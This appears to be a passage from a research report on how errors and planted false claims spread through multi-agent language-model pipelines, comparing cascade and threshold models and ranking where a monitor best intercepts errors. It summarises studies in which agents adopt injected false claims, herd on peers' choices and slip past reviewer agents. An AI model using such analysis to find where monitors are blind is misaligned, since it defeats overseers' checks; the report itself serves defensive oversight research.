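The same curves can describe a series of attempts. Suppose the researchers try to contaminate the Writer one after another. In the independent cascade, each has a 0.5 chance, however many have failed before. With equal weights in the linear threshold model, the first has a 1/3 chance. If it fails, the second has a 1/2 chance, and if that fails, the third is certain to succeed. Kempe and colleagues prove that any general threshold model has an equivalent cascade of this kind, provided the order of the attempts doesn't affect the overall chance of success.

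They also prove that delays don't affect which agents end up contaminated. This is convenient for pipelines, where one agent may answer in a second and another may search the web for ten minutes.

### Drawing the arrows in advance

Spread is easier to calculate if all the random draws happen before the pipeline runs. The independent cascade allows this because whether Researcher A would pass an error to the Writer depends on a draw that is independent of the rest of the run. An overseer can make that draw, and one for every other arrow, at the start. Arrows that would transmit an error are called live, and the others are called blocked. An agent ends up contaminated exactly when a path of live arrows leads to it from a source.

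This turns a process that unfolds over time into a counting exercise:

1. Draw each arrow as live or blocked, using its probability.
2. Count the agents that the sources can reach along live arrows, including the sources themselves.
3. Repeat for many draws, or for every possible draw, and take the average weighted by probability.

If every probability is 1, all the arrows are live, and the spread of a single source equals its descendant count. The independent cascade can therefore be seen as descendant count with agents that sometimes notice or ignore an error.

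The linear threshold model needs a different draw, which makes at most one of each agent's incoming arrows live. For agent v, the arrow from u is live with probability b(v,u), and no arrow is live with the remaining probability. This is a mathematical device that gives the right probabilities, and the Writer still reads all three researchers. The reason it works is easy to see in an acyclic graph. If the weights of the Writer's contaminated inputs add up to 2/3, a random threshold falls at or below that total with probability 2/3, and a live arrow comes from one of those inputs with the same probability. The same argument applies to each later agent in turn.

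Some rules can't be expressed with live arrows. Suppose the Writer accepts a claim only when two researchers agree on it. An error from one researcher must never get through, so neither arrow can ever be live. But then the error could not reach the Writer even when both researchers are contaminated. An overseer can still simulate this rule directly by running through the agents in order.

### Spread in the six-agent pipeline

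Suppose first that every arrow in the parts-ordering pipeline transmits an error with probability 0.5. If an error begins at Researcher C, then C counts as 1 and the Writer becomes contaminated with probability 0.5. The Executor stays uncontaminated only if the error is blocked on both the direct arrow from C (probability 0.5) and the two-arrow route through the Writer (probability 0.75). It therefore becomes contaminated with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The spread is 1 + 0.5 + 0.625 = 2.125.

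An error at the Planner takes more steps:

1. The Planner counts as 1, and each of the three researchers becomes contaminated with probability 0.5, which adds 1.5.
2. Each route from the Planner through one researcher to the Writer works with probability 0.25. The three routes share no arrows, so the Writer becomes contaminated with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.578.
3. The Executor reads both the Writer and Researcher C, and the Writer also reads C, so its two inputs are not independent. If C is contaminated, the Writer's probability is 0.719 and the Executor's is 0.680. If C is clean, they are 0.438 and 0.219. The two cases are equally likely, so the Executor's overall probability is 0.449.
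4. The total is 1 + 1.5 + 0.578 + 0.449 = 3.53.

Now suppose the linear threshold model applies and each agent weights its inputs equally. Each researcher's only input is the Planner, which therefore has a weight of 1. An error at the Planner contaminates all three researchers, then the Writer, because all its inputs are now contaminated, and then the Executor, so the spread is 6.

If an error starts at Researcher C, it contaminates the Writer with probability 1/3. The Executor's live arrow comes from C half the time, which makes contamination certain, and from the Writer the other half, which makes its probability 1/3. The Executor's overall probability of contamination is therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and the spread is 1 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 2.

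| Source of the error | Spread, cascade | Spread, threshold | Chance of reaching the Executor, cascade | Chance of reaching the Executor, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3.53 | 6 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Researcher C | 2.13 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Researcher A or B | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Writer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Executor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models rank the Planner first, but they differ greatly on how far its errors spread. Nearly all of that difference comes from assuming that researchers always accept the Planner's errors. If each researcher gives the Planner a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and the other weights stay the same, the Planner's spread in the linear threshold model falls from 6 to 3.5. Equal weights don't require the overseer to estimate anything, but they aren't neutral, because they assume that an agent with only one input always accepts that input's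 errors.

The ranking can also change with how much each agent matters to the overseer. Kempe and colleagues allow each node to have its own weight in the total, so an overseer who cares only about bad orders can give the Executor a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. In the independent cascade, an error at Researcher C is then worse than one at the Planner (0.63 against 0.45), because C is one arrow away from the Executor. In the linear threshold model, the Planner still ranks above Researcher C.

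On acyclic graphs, the linear threshold model is also easier to compute than the independent cascade. It needs only one pass through the agents, in which each agent's probability is the weighted sum of the probabilities of the agents it reads. *Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks with Time-Delayed Diffusion Process* (2012) proves that this takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even in a version of the model with delays. One pass is not enough for the independent cascade, because inputs with a common cause have to be worked through case by case, as with the Executor above. *On Budgeted Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (2012) proves that exact calculation for this model is #P-complete even on acyclic graphs, so no known method is fast on all of them.

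This hardly matters for a small pipeline. Eight arrows allow 256 combinations of live and blocked, which a computer can check quickly, but 40 arrows allow more than a trillion. *Linear-Time Exact Computation of Influence Spread on Bounded-Pathwidth Graphs* (Nakamura and Nishino, 2026) gives an exact method for larger graphs that are long and narrow. Its running time grows in proportion to the graph's length, but extremely fast with a measure of its width. For other graphs, an overseer can estimate the spread by simulation. In the 2003 conference version of their paper, Kempe and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each set of sources on a network of 10,748 researchers, and found the estimates about as good as those from 300,000.

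### One source or several

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple contagions, such as a cold or a football score, which can spread through contact with one source, from complex contagions, which require contact with two or more. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of later research, gives the example of the fax machine, which is of little use to someone who knows only one other owner.

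The number of sources is different from the number of exposures. If one exposure transmits a disease with probability P, then E exposures transmit it with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴱ, even if they all come from the same person. Under a rule that requires two sources, hearing the same claim ten times from one researcher has no effect.

The linear threshold model describes a simple contagion by this definition, despite its name. Its thresholds are random and can be very low, so a single contaminated researcher has a one-in-three chance of contaminating the Writer. To model a complex contagion, the overseer needs the general threshold model with a function that stays at 0 until enough inputs agree.

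Centola and Macy give several reasons for complex contagion, of which credibility applies most directly to agents. A surprising story is less likely to be one person's invention if several people tell it. Suppose all three researchers report which supplier is the manufacturer's authorized dealer, and the Writer accepts a name only if at least two of them give it. The other arrows keep their probability of 0.5.

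An error at Researcher A or B now stops there, so its spread falls from 1.75 to 1. The spread of an error at Researcher C falls only to 1.5, because C's findings also go straight to the Executor. For an error at the Planner, the spread barely changes, from 3.53 to 3.41. If the Planner names the wrong dealer, two or more researchers will repeat the mistake half the time, and the Writer will treat the repetition as confirmation. The rule protects against independent mistakes but does little against a mistake the researchers share.

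An error at A or B alone has a spread of 1, but errors at both have a spread of 3.5. The second error adds more than the first, which violates the diminishing returns that the greedy algorithm's guarantee requires. An agent's position also becomes less useful for predicting how far its errors spread. Researcher A still has three descendants, counting itself, but its errors reach no other agent unless another researcher makes the same mistake. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) makes the same point about social networks, where standard centrality measures tend to approximate complex contagions poorly.

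The two-of-three rule also blocks true claims that only one agent can supply. Only Researcher C looks up account numbers, so the Writer could never accept one. A more realistic function might require agreement about the dealer but trust C on payment details. Real agents may also switch less abruptly. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports S-shaped adoption curves.

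### Repeated messages and recovery

All three models assume that a contaminated agent stays contaminated. This is harmless when each agent runs once, but many pipelines have loops. If the Writer sends a draft back and Researcher A replies with the same wrong price, the independent cascade doesn't count the reply as a second chance to contaminate the Writer. All three models also rule out the Writer noticing the mistake and removing it from the next draft.

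Kempe and colleagues handle recovery by copying the graph once for each time step. Each copy of an agent reads the previous step's copies of its inputs and draws a new threshold, so an agent can be contaminated in one step and clean in the next. The copied graph is acyclic, much like the execution graph, and the standard models apply to it unchanged. Spread is then the number of contaminated copies, not contaminated agents, so a Writer that repeats an error in three drafts counts three times.

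The assumption that thresholds are drawn independently at each step fits language models poorly. An agent that has just accepted a claim, and still has its earlier answer in its prompt, will probably accept the claim again. Kempe and colleagues suggest that thresholds strongly but imperfectly correlated between steps would be more realistic, and leave that model for future work.

*From Spark to Fire* builds repetition and recovery into the rule itself. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t, then

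sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))],

where j runs over the agents that i reads. Each contaminated input gets a new chance, with probability β, in every round, and a contaminated agent recovers with probability δ. With β at 0.5, an agent that hears an error from one contaminated neighbour in three successive rounds accepts it at some point with probability 0.875. The equation gains speed by treating an agent's inputs as independent. In a single pass through the six-agent pipeline, that shortcut would put the Executor's risk from a Planner error at 0.467 instead of 0.449, a small overestimate.

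In the same model, β times the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix must exceed δ for an error to grow. This test is useless as a warning in an acyclic pipeline, where that eigenvalue is always 0. The pipeline would never meet the condition, even if every agent accepted every error and a mistake by the Planner reached all six. The test suits groups of agents that keep talking to one another.

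Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, divide the process more finely, into four states. An agent may not have received the claim, may have received it without using it, may be asserting it, or may have rejected it and still have the correction in its history. This distinguishes an agent that checks a claim before passing it on from one that passes it on and retracts it later, when other agents may already have read it. An agent can also become vulnerable again if it loses the correction, for instance when software shortens its history.

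Niu and colleagues also show that the effect of adding connections depends on whether a sender's influence is divided among them. If each connection carries the same influence however many there are, an agent with more readers does more damage. If each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, then in their basic model extra connections do not make it easier for a new error to start multiplying. A Planner that sends the same full list to every researcher fits the first case better, since adding a fourth researcher would not weaken the message to the other three.

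### What the message contains

None of the three models represents what a message says. An agent is either contaminated or clean, and a wrong account number spreads by the same rule as a wrong delivery date. An overseer can partly correct for this by using different probabilities for different kinds of claim. For the general threshold model, that means measuring a separate function for each kind of claim, and possibly for each number of inputs. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that neither the count nor the fraction of agreeing contacts alone explained agents' responses, which also varied with the content.

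A yes-or-no state also can't represent an error that shrinks or changes as it travels. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) replace it with scores from 0 to 1 on several channels, including factual errors, hallucinations and irrelevance to the task. They estimate one matrix for how upstream errors enter an agent's input and another for how the agent transforms them, then multiply these matrices along the execution graph. The model can therefore represent an error that weakens at one agent and grows at the next, or an unsupported claim in the input that leads to a factual error in the output. This approach needs more measurement, because fitting the matrices takes paired runs with and without an injected error.

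The table compares the standard models on these points. The general threshold model requires 13 numbers for the six-agent pipeline: one for each researcher, three for the Executor's possible sets of contaminated inputs, and seven for the Writer's.

| | Independent cascade | Linear threshold | General threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed | A probability for each arrow (8 in the example) | A weight for each arrow (8), or none to estimate if inputs count equally | A value for every set of contaminated inputs (13) |
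| Repeated exposure | One chance per arrow; further chances need an unrolled graph | A repeated message adds no weight | A repeated message has no effect unless the unrolled graph gives it its own node |
| Recovery | None, unless the overseer adds a recovery rate or unrolls the graph | Only in an unrolled graph, with a new threshold at each step | Only in an unrolled graph, with a new threshold at each step |
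| Message content | Ignored; needs separate probabilities for each kind of claim | Ignored; needs separate weights for each kind of claim | Ignored; needs a separate function for each kind of claim |
| Plausible pipeline | Agents that copy or use separate facts from each input, so that one bad input is enough, such as an Executor that needs both a price and an account number | Agents that blend several answers to the same question, such as a Writer that combines three cost estimates | Agents that vote, cross-check or trust some inputs more than others on particular subjects |

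## Do language-model agents pass on errors as the models assume?

The evidence is mixed. A simple cascade model can reproduce how many agents in a small group end up repeating an error, but it predicts much less reliably what happens at a particular agent or connection between agents. When agents hear from several others, they also respond to how many agree, how plausible the claim is and who is making it.

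### Fitting a cascade to small groups

*From Spark to Fire* contains the most direct test of a cascade model, one with a transmission rate β and a recovery rate δ. The researchers gave a random codeword to a group of five agents and counted an agent as contaminated if its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each of four ways of connecting the agents, then fitted β and δ to the average share of contaminated agents.

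| Wiring | β | δ | Mean squared error | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized (a hub and four workers) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| Layered (a one-way chain) | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.0008 | 0.92 |
| Layered, with some links back up the chain | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.0045 | 0.82 |
| Decentralized (every agent reads every other) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 0.98 |

The fitted curves typically miss the observed averages by 3 to 7 percentage points. This is close, but the test is easy to pass because each fit adjusts two rates to match only four averages. Each fit also starts every agent at the same probability, the first-round average, so it ignores which agent had the codeword.

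The researchers compared the cascade with only one other rule, which adds up the influence of an agent's inputs and converts the total to a probability. The two fit almost equally well in the centralized and decentralized groups. The cascade fit much better in the one-way chain, where agents nearly always copied the codeword. But the researchers capped β at 1 in their search, which gives the other rule at most a 63% chance of success from a single input, so it could not have matched that chain. They did not fit a linear threshold or an S-shaped curve.

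A codeword also has no meaning, so this experiment measures copying rather than reliance on a false claim. In another test, the researchers put an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and ran six popular agent frameworks with three or four agents each. In five of them, every agent adopted the claim, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Several of these systems had an agent assigned to review the others' work.

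### Transmission rates depend on the wiring

β ranges from 0.37 in the decentralized group, where each agent reads four others, to 0.92 in the chain, where each reads one. It should stay roughly the same across wirings if it measured how readily an agent accepts an error from one input. When all four inputs in the decentralized group are contaminated, the chance that at least one passes on the error in a given round is 1 − 0.63⁴ = 0.84, close to the chain's 0.92. Agents may therefore be responding to the share of their inputs that contain the codeword. If so, adding inputs lowers the rate for each connection, and an overseer who rewires a pipeline has to estimate β again.

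The difference is large enough to affect where a monitor should go. In the six-agent pipeline, with β at 0.37 on every arrow, an error at the Planner contaminates 2.7 agents on average and reaches the Executor with probability 0.24, while an error at Researcher C reaches it with probability 0.46. With β at 0.92, the Planner's error contaminates 5.7 agents on average, and both errors reach the Executor with probability 0.99. An overseer who wants to prevent bad orders therefore has a clear reason to monitor Researcher C rather than the Planner at the low rate, but almost none at the high rate.

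β also varies between frameworks with the same wiring. The researchers fitted their equation to logs of the six frameworks handling false claims in realistic tasks. β was 0.22 and 0.47 in two star-shaped frameworks, and 0.59 and 0.985 in two chains. These fits were looser, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points. A plainly stated false claim rarely contaminated the final output, but in five of the frameworks it usually did when the message made it look like a normal part of the job.

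The equation differs most from the measurements when a false claim starts at a worker instead of the hub. In two star-shaped frameworks, a false claim that began at the hub reached every agent. When it began at a worker, the contamination rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. This supports the premise that position predicts influence, at least in a star. But with the rates fitted to the five-agent star, the equation predicts that a claim starting at a worker will reach 99% of agents within five rounds, because the hub soon picks it up and passes it to everyone. With no recovery in the equation, the starting point affects only how quickly the claim spreads.

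The frameworks probably gave workers fewer chances to spread the claim than the equation assumes. In LangGraph, the framework with the 9.7% rate, a supervisor calls one worker at a time and may never call the one with the false claim. If the rate is a share of agents, many of these workers probably never repeated the claim, because a single contaminated worker would already be 25% of a four-agent system. An overseer would need to know how often each worker runs and have separate rates for messages from the hub and messages to it.

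### A warning sign that can fail in both directions

The spectral criterion predicts that a small error will grow if β times the adjacency matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds δ. In an acyclic pipeline that eigenvalue is 0, so the criterion never predicts growth. In the *From Spark to Fire* experiments, however, the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the one-way chain, where δ was 0.005 and the criterion predicts that the codeword will die out.

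The criterion can also be met when little spreads. The researchers added a software layer that checked claims and blocked or returned the false ones. With its strictest setting, the final share of contaminated agents was 4% in a star network and 8% in a mesh, but β times the eigenvalue still exceeded δ in both. This was because the fitted recovery rate, δ, was 0, and without recovery any positive β meets the criterion if the network has a cycle. The researchers describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

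In a pipeline that runs once, a route of k arrows transmits an error with probability βᵏ, so the expected number of contaminated agents is at most the sum of βᵏ over all routes from the source, including the route of length 0. This sum is Katz centrality with α set to β. In a five-agent chain with β at 0.92, it is 1 + 0.92 + 0.85 + 0.78 + 0.72 = 4.26 agents. Where routes rejoin, the sum is slightly too high because it counts some agents more than once. For the Planner in the six-agent pipeline with β at 0.5, it gives 3.88, while the exact expected number is 3.53.

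### Following errors from one agent to the next

Average curves don't show which agents pass errors on and which stop them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tracked errors through a chain of agents that writes financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings. They altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output, then looked for the wrong numbers at each later stage.

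When no checks were added, the matching software found 96.8% of the wrong figures in the Researcher's text, 92.2% in the Analyst's, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the Reviewer's. (The software could not recognize the 3.2% missing at the start.) The Analyst therefore kept about 95% of the wrong figures it received, the Writer 71% and the Reviewer 92%. A single rate of 0.86 at each step would give the right total at the end of the chain. But it would predict that 83% of the errors remain after the Analyst, instead of 92%, and would not show that most of the losses occur at the Writer.

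Some of those losses may not have made the reports any safer. A Writer can leave out a wrong cost figure but still conclude from it that costs rose sharply. Matching numbers would miss this reliance, so the true contamination rate could be higher.

The same experiment gives some evidence against treating the steps as independent. Singh and Pawar added an automatic check after each of the three hand-offs, estimated each check's chance of missing an error, and multiplied the three estimates. This predicted that 10.6% of the errors would survive, but 16.2% did. They attribute the gap to numbers that agents had rounded or rewritten in other units, which the checks could fail to recognize. An error that escapes one check for this reason is more likely to escape the next.

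In longer runs, an error can pass through several steps before it becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failures and finds a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. On one benchmark, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten cases. All 95 runs had failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents stop an error. In 26 of them, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure. An overseer who simulates one source of error at a time would miss such combinations.

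### Adoption curves for agents that hear from peers

In the independent cascade, the first contaminated input adds more risk than any later one. Banerjee and Moghaddas found a different pattern when they told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked it to adopt or decline the claim. They calculated the probability of adoption from the language model's scores for the two answers. As the number of peers rose from 0 to 10, the probability followed an S-shaped curve. The first few endorsements had little effect, the next few had a large one, and the last few added little.

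The number of peers needed to reach a 50% chance of adoption varied widely. For a plausible temperature, it took 3 peers if they were professional meteorologists and 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumors. In a replication with a second language model, the number rose from 2.1 for a forecast of 22°C to 9.9 for one of 45°C. Agents told to be highly skeptical never adopted a claim, while those told to be trusting and socially attuned could adopt one after a single endorsement. One probability for each arrow can't represent these differences unless the overseer estimates it separately for each kind of claim, source and agent.

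The shape of the curve also affects which networks are vulnerable. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated 30 agents with about six neighbours each, 12% of whom believed the claim at the start. In a clustered network, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, the claim reached 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% in a random network with the same number of connections. Clustering helps a claim that needs reinforcement because believers are more likely to share a neighbour who has not yet adopted it. The gap also appeared with the second language model (83% against 65%) and with claims about commuting times (62% against 48%). Banerjee and Moghaddas ran these tests near a tipping point, where small differences in wiring can have the largest effect.

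False beliefs were also hard to remove. The researchers gradually increased the share of agents that always believed the claim, then reduced it to zero. Once the population had reached consensus, it stayed there even after all these committed agents were gone. The cascade equation assumes that an agent recovers at the same rate δ whatever its neighbours believe, but in this experiment an agent surrounded by believers almost never gave up the claim. This suggests that catching an error early can matter more than the equation implies.

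*From Spark to Fire* also reports that errors do more damage when they are corrected late, but its evidence on this point is weaker. The number of contaminated rounds rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. Contaminated rounds have more time to accumulate before a later correction, so this result alone does not show that agents resist being corrected.

The adoption curves come from two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, and from forecasts that the agents could not check. The standard prompt also told the agent, "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too." This describes a threshold, so the S shape may partly result from the prompt. If agents in real pipelines have such curves, the greedy algorithm loses its guarantee because, as *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) notes, rules that require several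 contaminated neighbours are not submodular.

Data from a larger population are harder to interpret. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, studied 90,704 agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. They looked for phrases that spread between agents and concluded that repeated exposure has diminishing returns. However, their coefficients describe log-odds, not probabilities. If exposure enters their formula as a plain count, the probability of adoption is 0.8% with no exposures, 3.2% with 5, 8.8% with 10, 16.5% with 15 and 21.8% with 20. The gains grow at first and then shrink, so the curve is S-shaped. Their method also counts matching phrases as short as two words, so many of the apparent adoptions could be coincidences.

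### The number of inputs and the content of the message

Banerjee and Moghaddas assumed in their network simulations that only the share of believing neighbours matters. Their software expressed that share out of ten, so an agent with one believer among two neighbours received the same prompt as an agent with five among ten. Baumann and Starnini found that this assumption failed when they asked Mistral-7B whether it would reshare a political post, given how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. With 2 supporters out of 10, the probability of resharing was at most 0.01 for all four posts. With 20 out of 100, the same share, it was between 0.20 and 0.94.

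Content mattered most when an agent had few contacts. With one supporter out of three contacts, the agent shared a post about the right to own a gun with probability 0.82, but each of the other three posts with probability 0.23 or less. One supporter was usually enough for the gun post, as in a simple contagion, while the other posts usually needed reinforcement. The same language model and prompt can therefore require different spread models for different messages.

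The researchers then used these probabilities to predict how posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched simulations in which the language model made every decision. When they averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, the mean error in predicted reach was 17 to 38 percentage points in a hub-heavy network, depending on the post. The error was zero in a network where every agent had the same number of contacts.

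The close match is partly due to the design. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements captured everything that could affect their decisions. They were also trying to maximize engagement, and an agent can reshare a post without relying on it. But the finding about the number of contacts applies to pipelines too. An overseer who measures how the Writer responds to three researchers can't assume it will respond the same way after the company adds seven more.

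### Herding on earlier choices

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages, through a running total of earlier agents' choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song had already received, with the songs listed either in random order or most popular first.

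Seeing the totals changed the results for every model. In a population of 720 agents, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when songs appeared in random order and for all 13 when popular songs came first. An agent's influence depended heavily on when it acted, even though all the agents had the same job. If a pipeline shows agents a running vote, an overseer may need to monitor the earliest votes more closely than later ones.

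The agent populations also corrected themselves less reliably than people did. In an earlier experiment with human listeners, popularity moved closer to independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 groups. Among language models, the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The comparison is loose because the people heard the music and chose which songs to download. More capable models were less prone to herding. When popular songs came first, a model's score on a general intelligence index had a rank correlation of −0.85 with its divergence from independent choices. None of the choices was right or wrong, so the experiment measures susceptibility to popularity, not to factual error.

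### A constant acceptance rate that came from the design

One experiment seems to support the cascade model's assumption that each exposure has the same chance of passing on an error. Niu and colleagues gave one of six grok-4.3 agents a false answer and varied how many neighbours each agent had. The average number of neighbours that accepted the answer rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. The acceptance rate was one third each time, so the error spread further only because more agents were exposed to it.

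The constant rate resulted from how the researchers set up the task. Each agent had its own information, with a reliability label between 0.74 and 0.90, and saw a false answer labelled 0.80. Agents followed the labels in all 420 decisions. The two with lower-rated information accepted the false answer, the one with an equal rating said it was unsure, and the three with higher ratings kept the correct answer. The average acceptance rate was therefore one third, although each agent either always accepted the false answer or never did. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how often agents spontaneously adopt errors.

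If each connection had an independent one-third chance of transmitting the false answer, the answer would eventually reach about 69% of the other agents in the fully connected group. In the experiment it reached 33%. The researchers asked each agent only once, when it first saw the false answer, so the experiment can't show whether repeated exposure would have persuaded the agents that rejected it. But if an agent that rejects the answer from one sender tends to reject it from others too, repeated attempts will spread it less than the independent cascade model predicts.

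### Handing work on and polling peers

The experiments' results may differ because the agents had different tasks. In the financial chain, the Analyst needs the Researcher's figures and has no other source for them. In the temperature experiment, the agent sees only a tally of opinions and can decline the claim without consequence. An agent might accept a single error as material for its work, but adopt an opinion only when several others agree on it. This is an inference, because none of these studies gave the same model the same claim both as material for its work and as an opinion.

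Several results count against the idea that the studies disagree because agents hand work on in only some of them. Agents often reshared the post about guns when only one contact supported it, and grok-4.3 accepted a single peer's answer if that peer looked more reliable. *From Spark to Fire* also found that errors spread quickly to nearly all agents in group discussions. The content of a claim and the credibility of its source might explain much of the disagreement. The studies also used different models and prompts.

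If the distinction is real, one pipeline may need both kinds of rule. A single error could be enough to mislead the next agent when the Planner hands out questions or Researcher C supplies an account number, while the Writer might accept a claim about the authorized dealer only if several researchers agree on it. The general threshold model can combine these rules.

An overseer could measure the 13 probabilities that this model needs for the six-agent pipeline. Baumann and Starnini made 200 calls for each probability, which keeps the standard error at or below 0.035. At that rate, the overseer would need 2,600 calls for each kind of claim. To test the inference about handing work on, the overseer could give the Writer the same wrong dealer twice, once as a finding to use in the order and once as the opinion of one researcher out of three. The overseer would need to repeat the measurements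 whenever the company changed an agent's model, its prompt or the number of inputs it reads.

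## Why the most influential agent may be the wrong one to monitor

An overseer can calculate each agent's spread from estimated transmission probabilities. In the six-agent pipeline, the Planner has the largest spread, but a monitor there would miss mistakes made by later agents, because it reads only the Planner's list of questions and nothing flows back to the Planner. For example, it would not catch a wrong price found by Researcher A or a delivery date misread by the Writer.

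### Spread, detection and interception

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- Spread is the expected number of agents contaminated by an error that begins at this agent.
- Detection is the probability that an error beginning anywhere in the pipeline reaches this agent.
- Interception is the expected number of contaminated outputs that a monitor at this agent prevents.

The table gives all three for the parts-ordering pipeline. Exactly one of the six agents makes an error, each with equal probability, and every arrow transmits an error with probability 0.5. The monitor is perfect, so it corrects any contaminated output before another agent reads it. Without a monitor, an average of 1.94 outputs are contaminated.

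| Monitored agent | Spread | Detection | Interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3.53 | 0.167 | 0.59 |
| Researcher A or B | 1.75 | 0.250 | 0.41 |
| Researcher C | 2.13 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Writer | 1.50 | 0.513 | 0.73 |
| Executor | 1.00 | 0.512 | 0.51 |

The Planner ranks first for spread but last for detection, because the only errors that reach it are its own. The Writer has the second-lowest spread but is the best place for a monitor, because it receives errors from four other agents and a correction there also protects the Executor.

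In an acyclic pipeline, an agent's interception is at most its detection multiplied by its spread. The product counts every output that an error contaminates through that agent, including some that the error would also have reached by another route. For the Writer, the product is 0.77 but the actual interception is 0.73, because some errors also reach the Executor directly from Researcher C. The product is exact for the Planner and the Executor, where there is no such alternative route. It is a quick way to find promising positions, although it ranks Researcher C (0.53) slightly above the Executor (0.51), which actually has the higher interception.

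The Writer's lead over the Planner doesn't depend on setting the rate to 0.5. At 0.37, the lowest rate fitted in *From Spark to Fire*'s codeword experiments, a monitor on the Writer prevents 0.55 contaminated outputs and one on the Planner prevents 0.45. At 0.92, the highest rate, they prevent 1.26 and 0.96.

### Detection as spread on the reversed graph

Detection and spread are the same calculation run in opposite directions. Once the overseer has drawn the live arrows, an error at Researcher A reaches the Executor exactly when a path of them leads from A to the Executor. If the overseer then turns every arrow around, the same path leads from the Executor to A. Counting the sources that can reach an agent is therefore the same as counting the agents it can reach on the reversed graph. With n agents, all equally likely to be the source,

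detection(v) = (1/n) × spread of v on the reversed graph.

On the reversed graph, the Writer reaches itself with probability 1, each of the three researchers with probability 0.5, and the Planner with probability 0.578. Its spread is the sum of these, 3.078, and dividing by 6 gives 0.513.

*Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues, 2012) proves this relationship for sets of nodes and uses it to find good spreaders quickly. The method picks a node at random, follows live arrows backwards to find every node that would have influenced it, and repeats. Nodes that turn up in many of these searches have a large spread. An overseer who wants good detectors can do the opposite by picking a random source, simulating the error forwards, and recording which agents it reaches.

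Because the result covers sets of agents, any algorithm that finds the k best spreaders will also find the k best detectors when run on the reversed graph. If some agents err more often than others, the overseer can weight each agent on the reversed graph by its chance of being the source of an error.

The shortcut works only for models with live arrows, so it can't be used if the Writer accepts a claim only when two of the three researchers assert it. Running the pipeline forwards under that rule gives detection probabilities of 0.25 for the Writer and 0.40 for the Executor, which are no longer close.

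### How often the objectives disagree

Epidemiologists have compared the same three objectives, which they call influence maximization, sentinel surveillance and vaccination. Vaccinating a person is much like putting a perfect monitor on an agent, because a vaccinated person can neither catch a disease nor pass it on. Holme (2017), in *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology*, calculated all three objectives exactly for every connected network of three to seven nodes, using a model in which infected people recover at a fixed rate. For surveillance, the study measured how soon an outbreak reached the chosen node or died out. The smallest network in which the best node is different for each objective has seven nodes, and this happens only in a narrow range of infection rates. When two nodes are chosen for each objective, the three best pairs can have no nodes in common in a network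 with only six nodes and eight connections.

The best nodes for spreading and the best nodes for vaccination differed most. The best nodes for all three objectives were more similar when the infection rate was low, because outbreaks then die out quickly and a node's number of neighbours matters most.

That agreement does not hold in one-way pipelines. In Holme's networks, infection can cross a connection in either direction, so a node with many neighbours is likely to both catch and spread a disease. When transmission in a pipeline is very unlikely, spread depends on an agent's out-degree, detection on its in-degree, and interception on the sum of the two. The Planner has the highest out-degree, while the Writer has the highest in-degree and the highest total, so the top-ranked agent still depends on the objective.

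Larger networks show a similar gap between spreading and blocking. In *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, Radicchi and Castellano (2016) used the independent cascade model on 51 real networks to compare the best sets of spreaders with "superblockers", the nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. The two sets had few members in common. Cascades started at the superblockers often reached fewer nodes than cascades started at the same number of randomly chosen nodes. The study did not test how well the best spreaders block. It also chose blockers by the size of the pieces they leave behind, which is related to interception but not identical.

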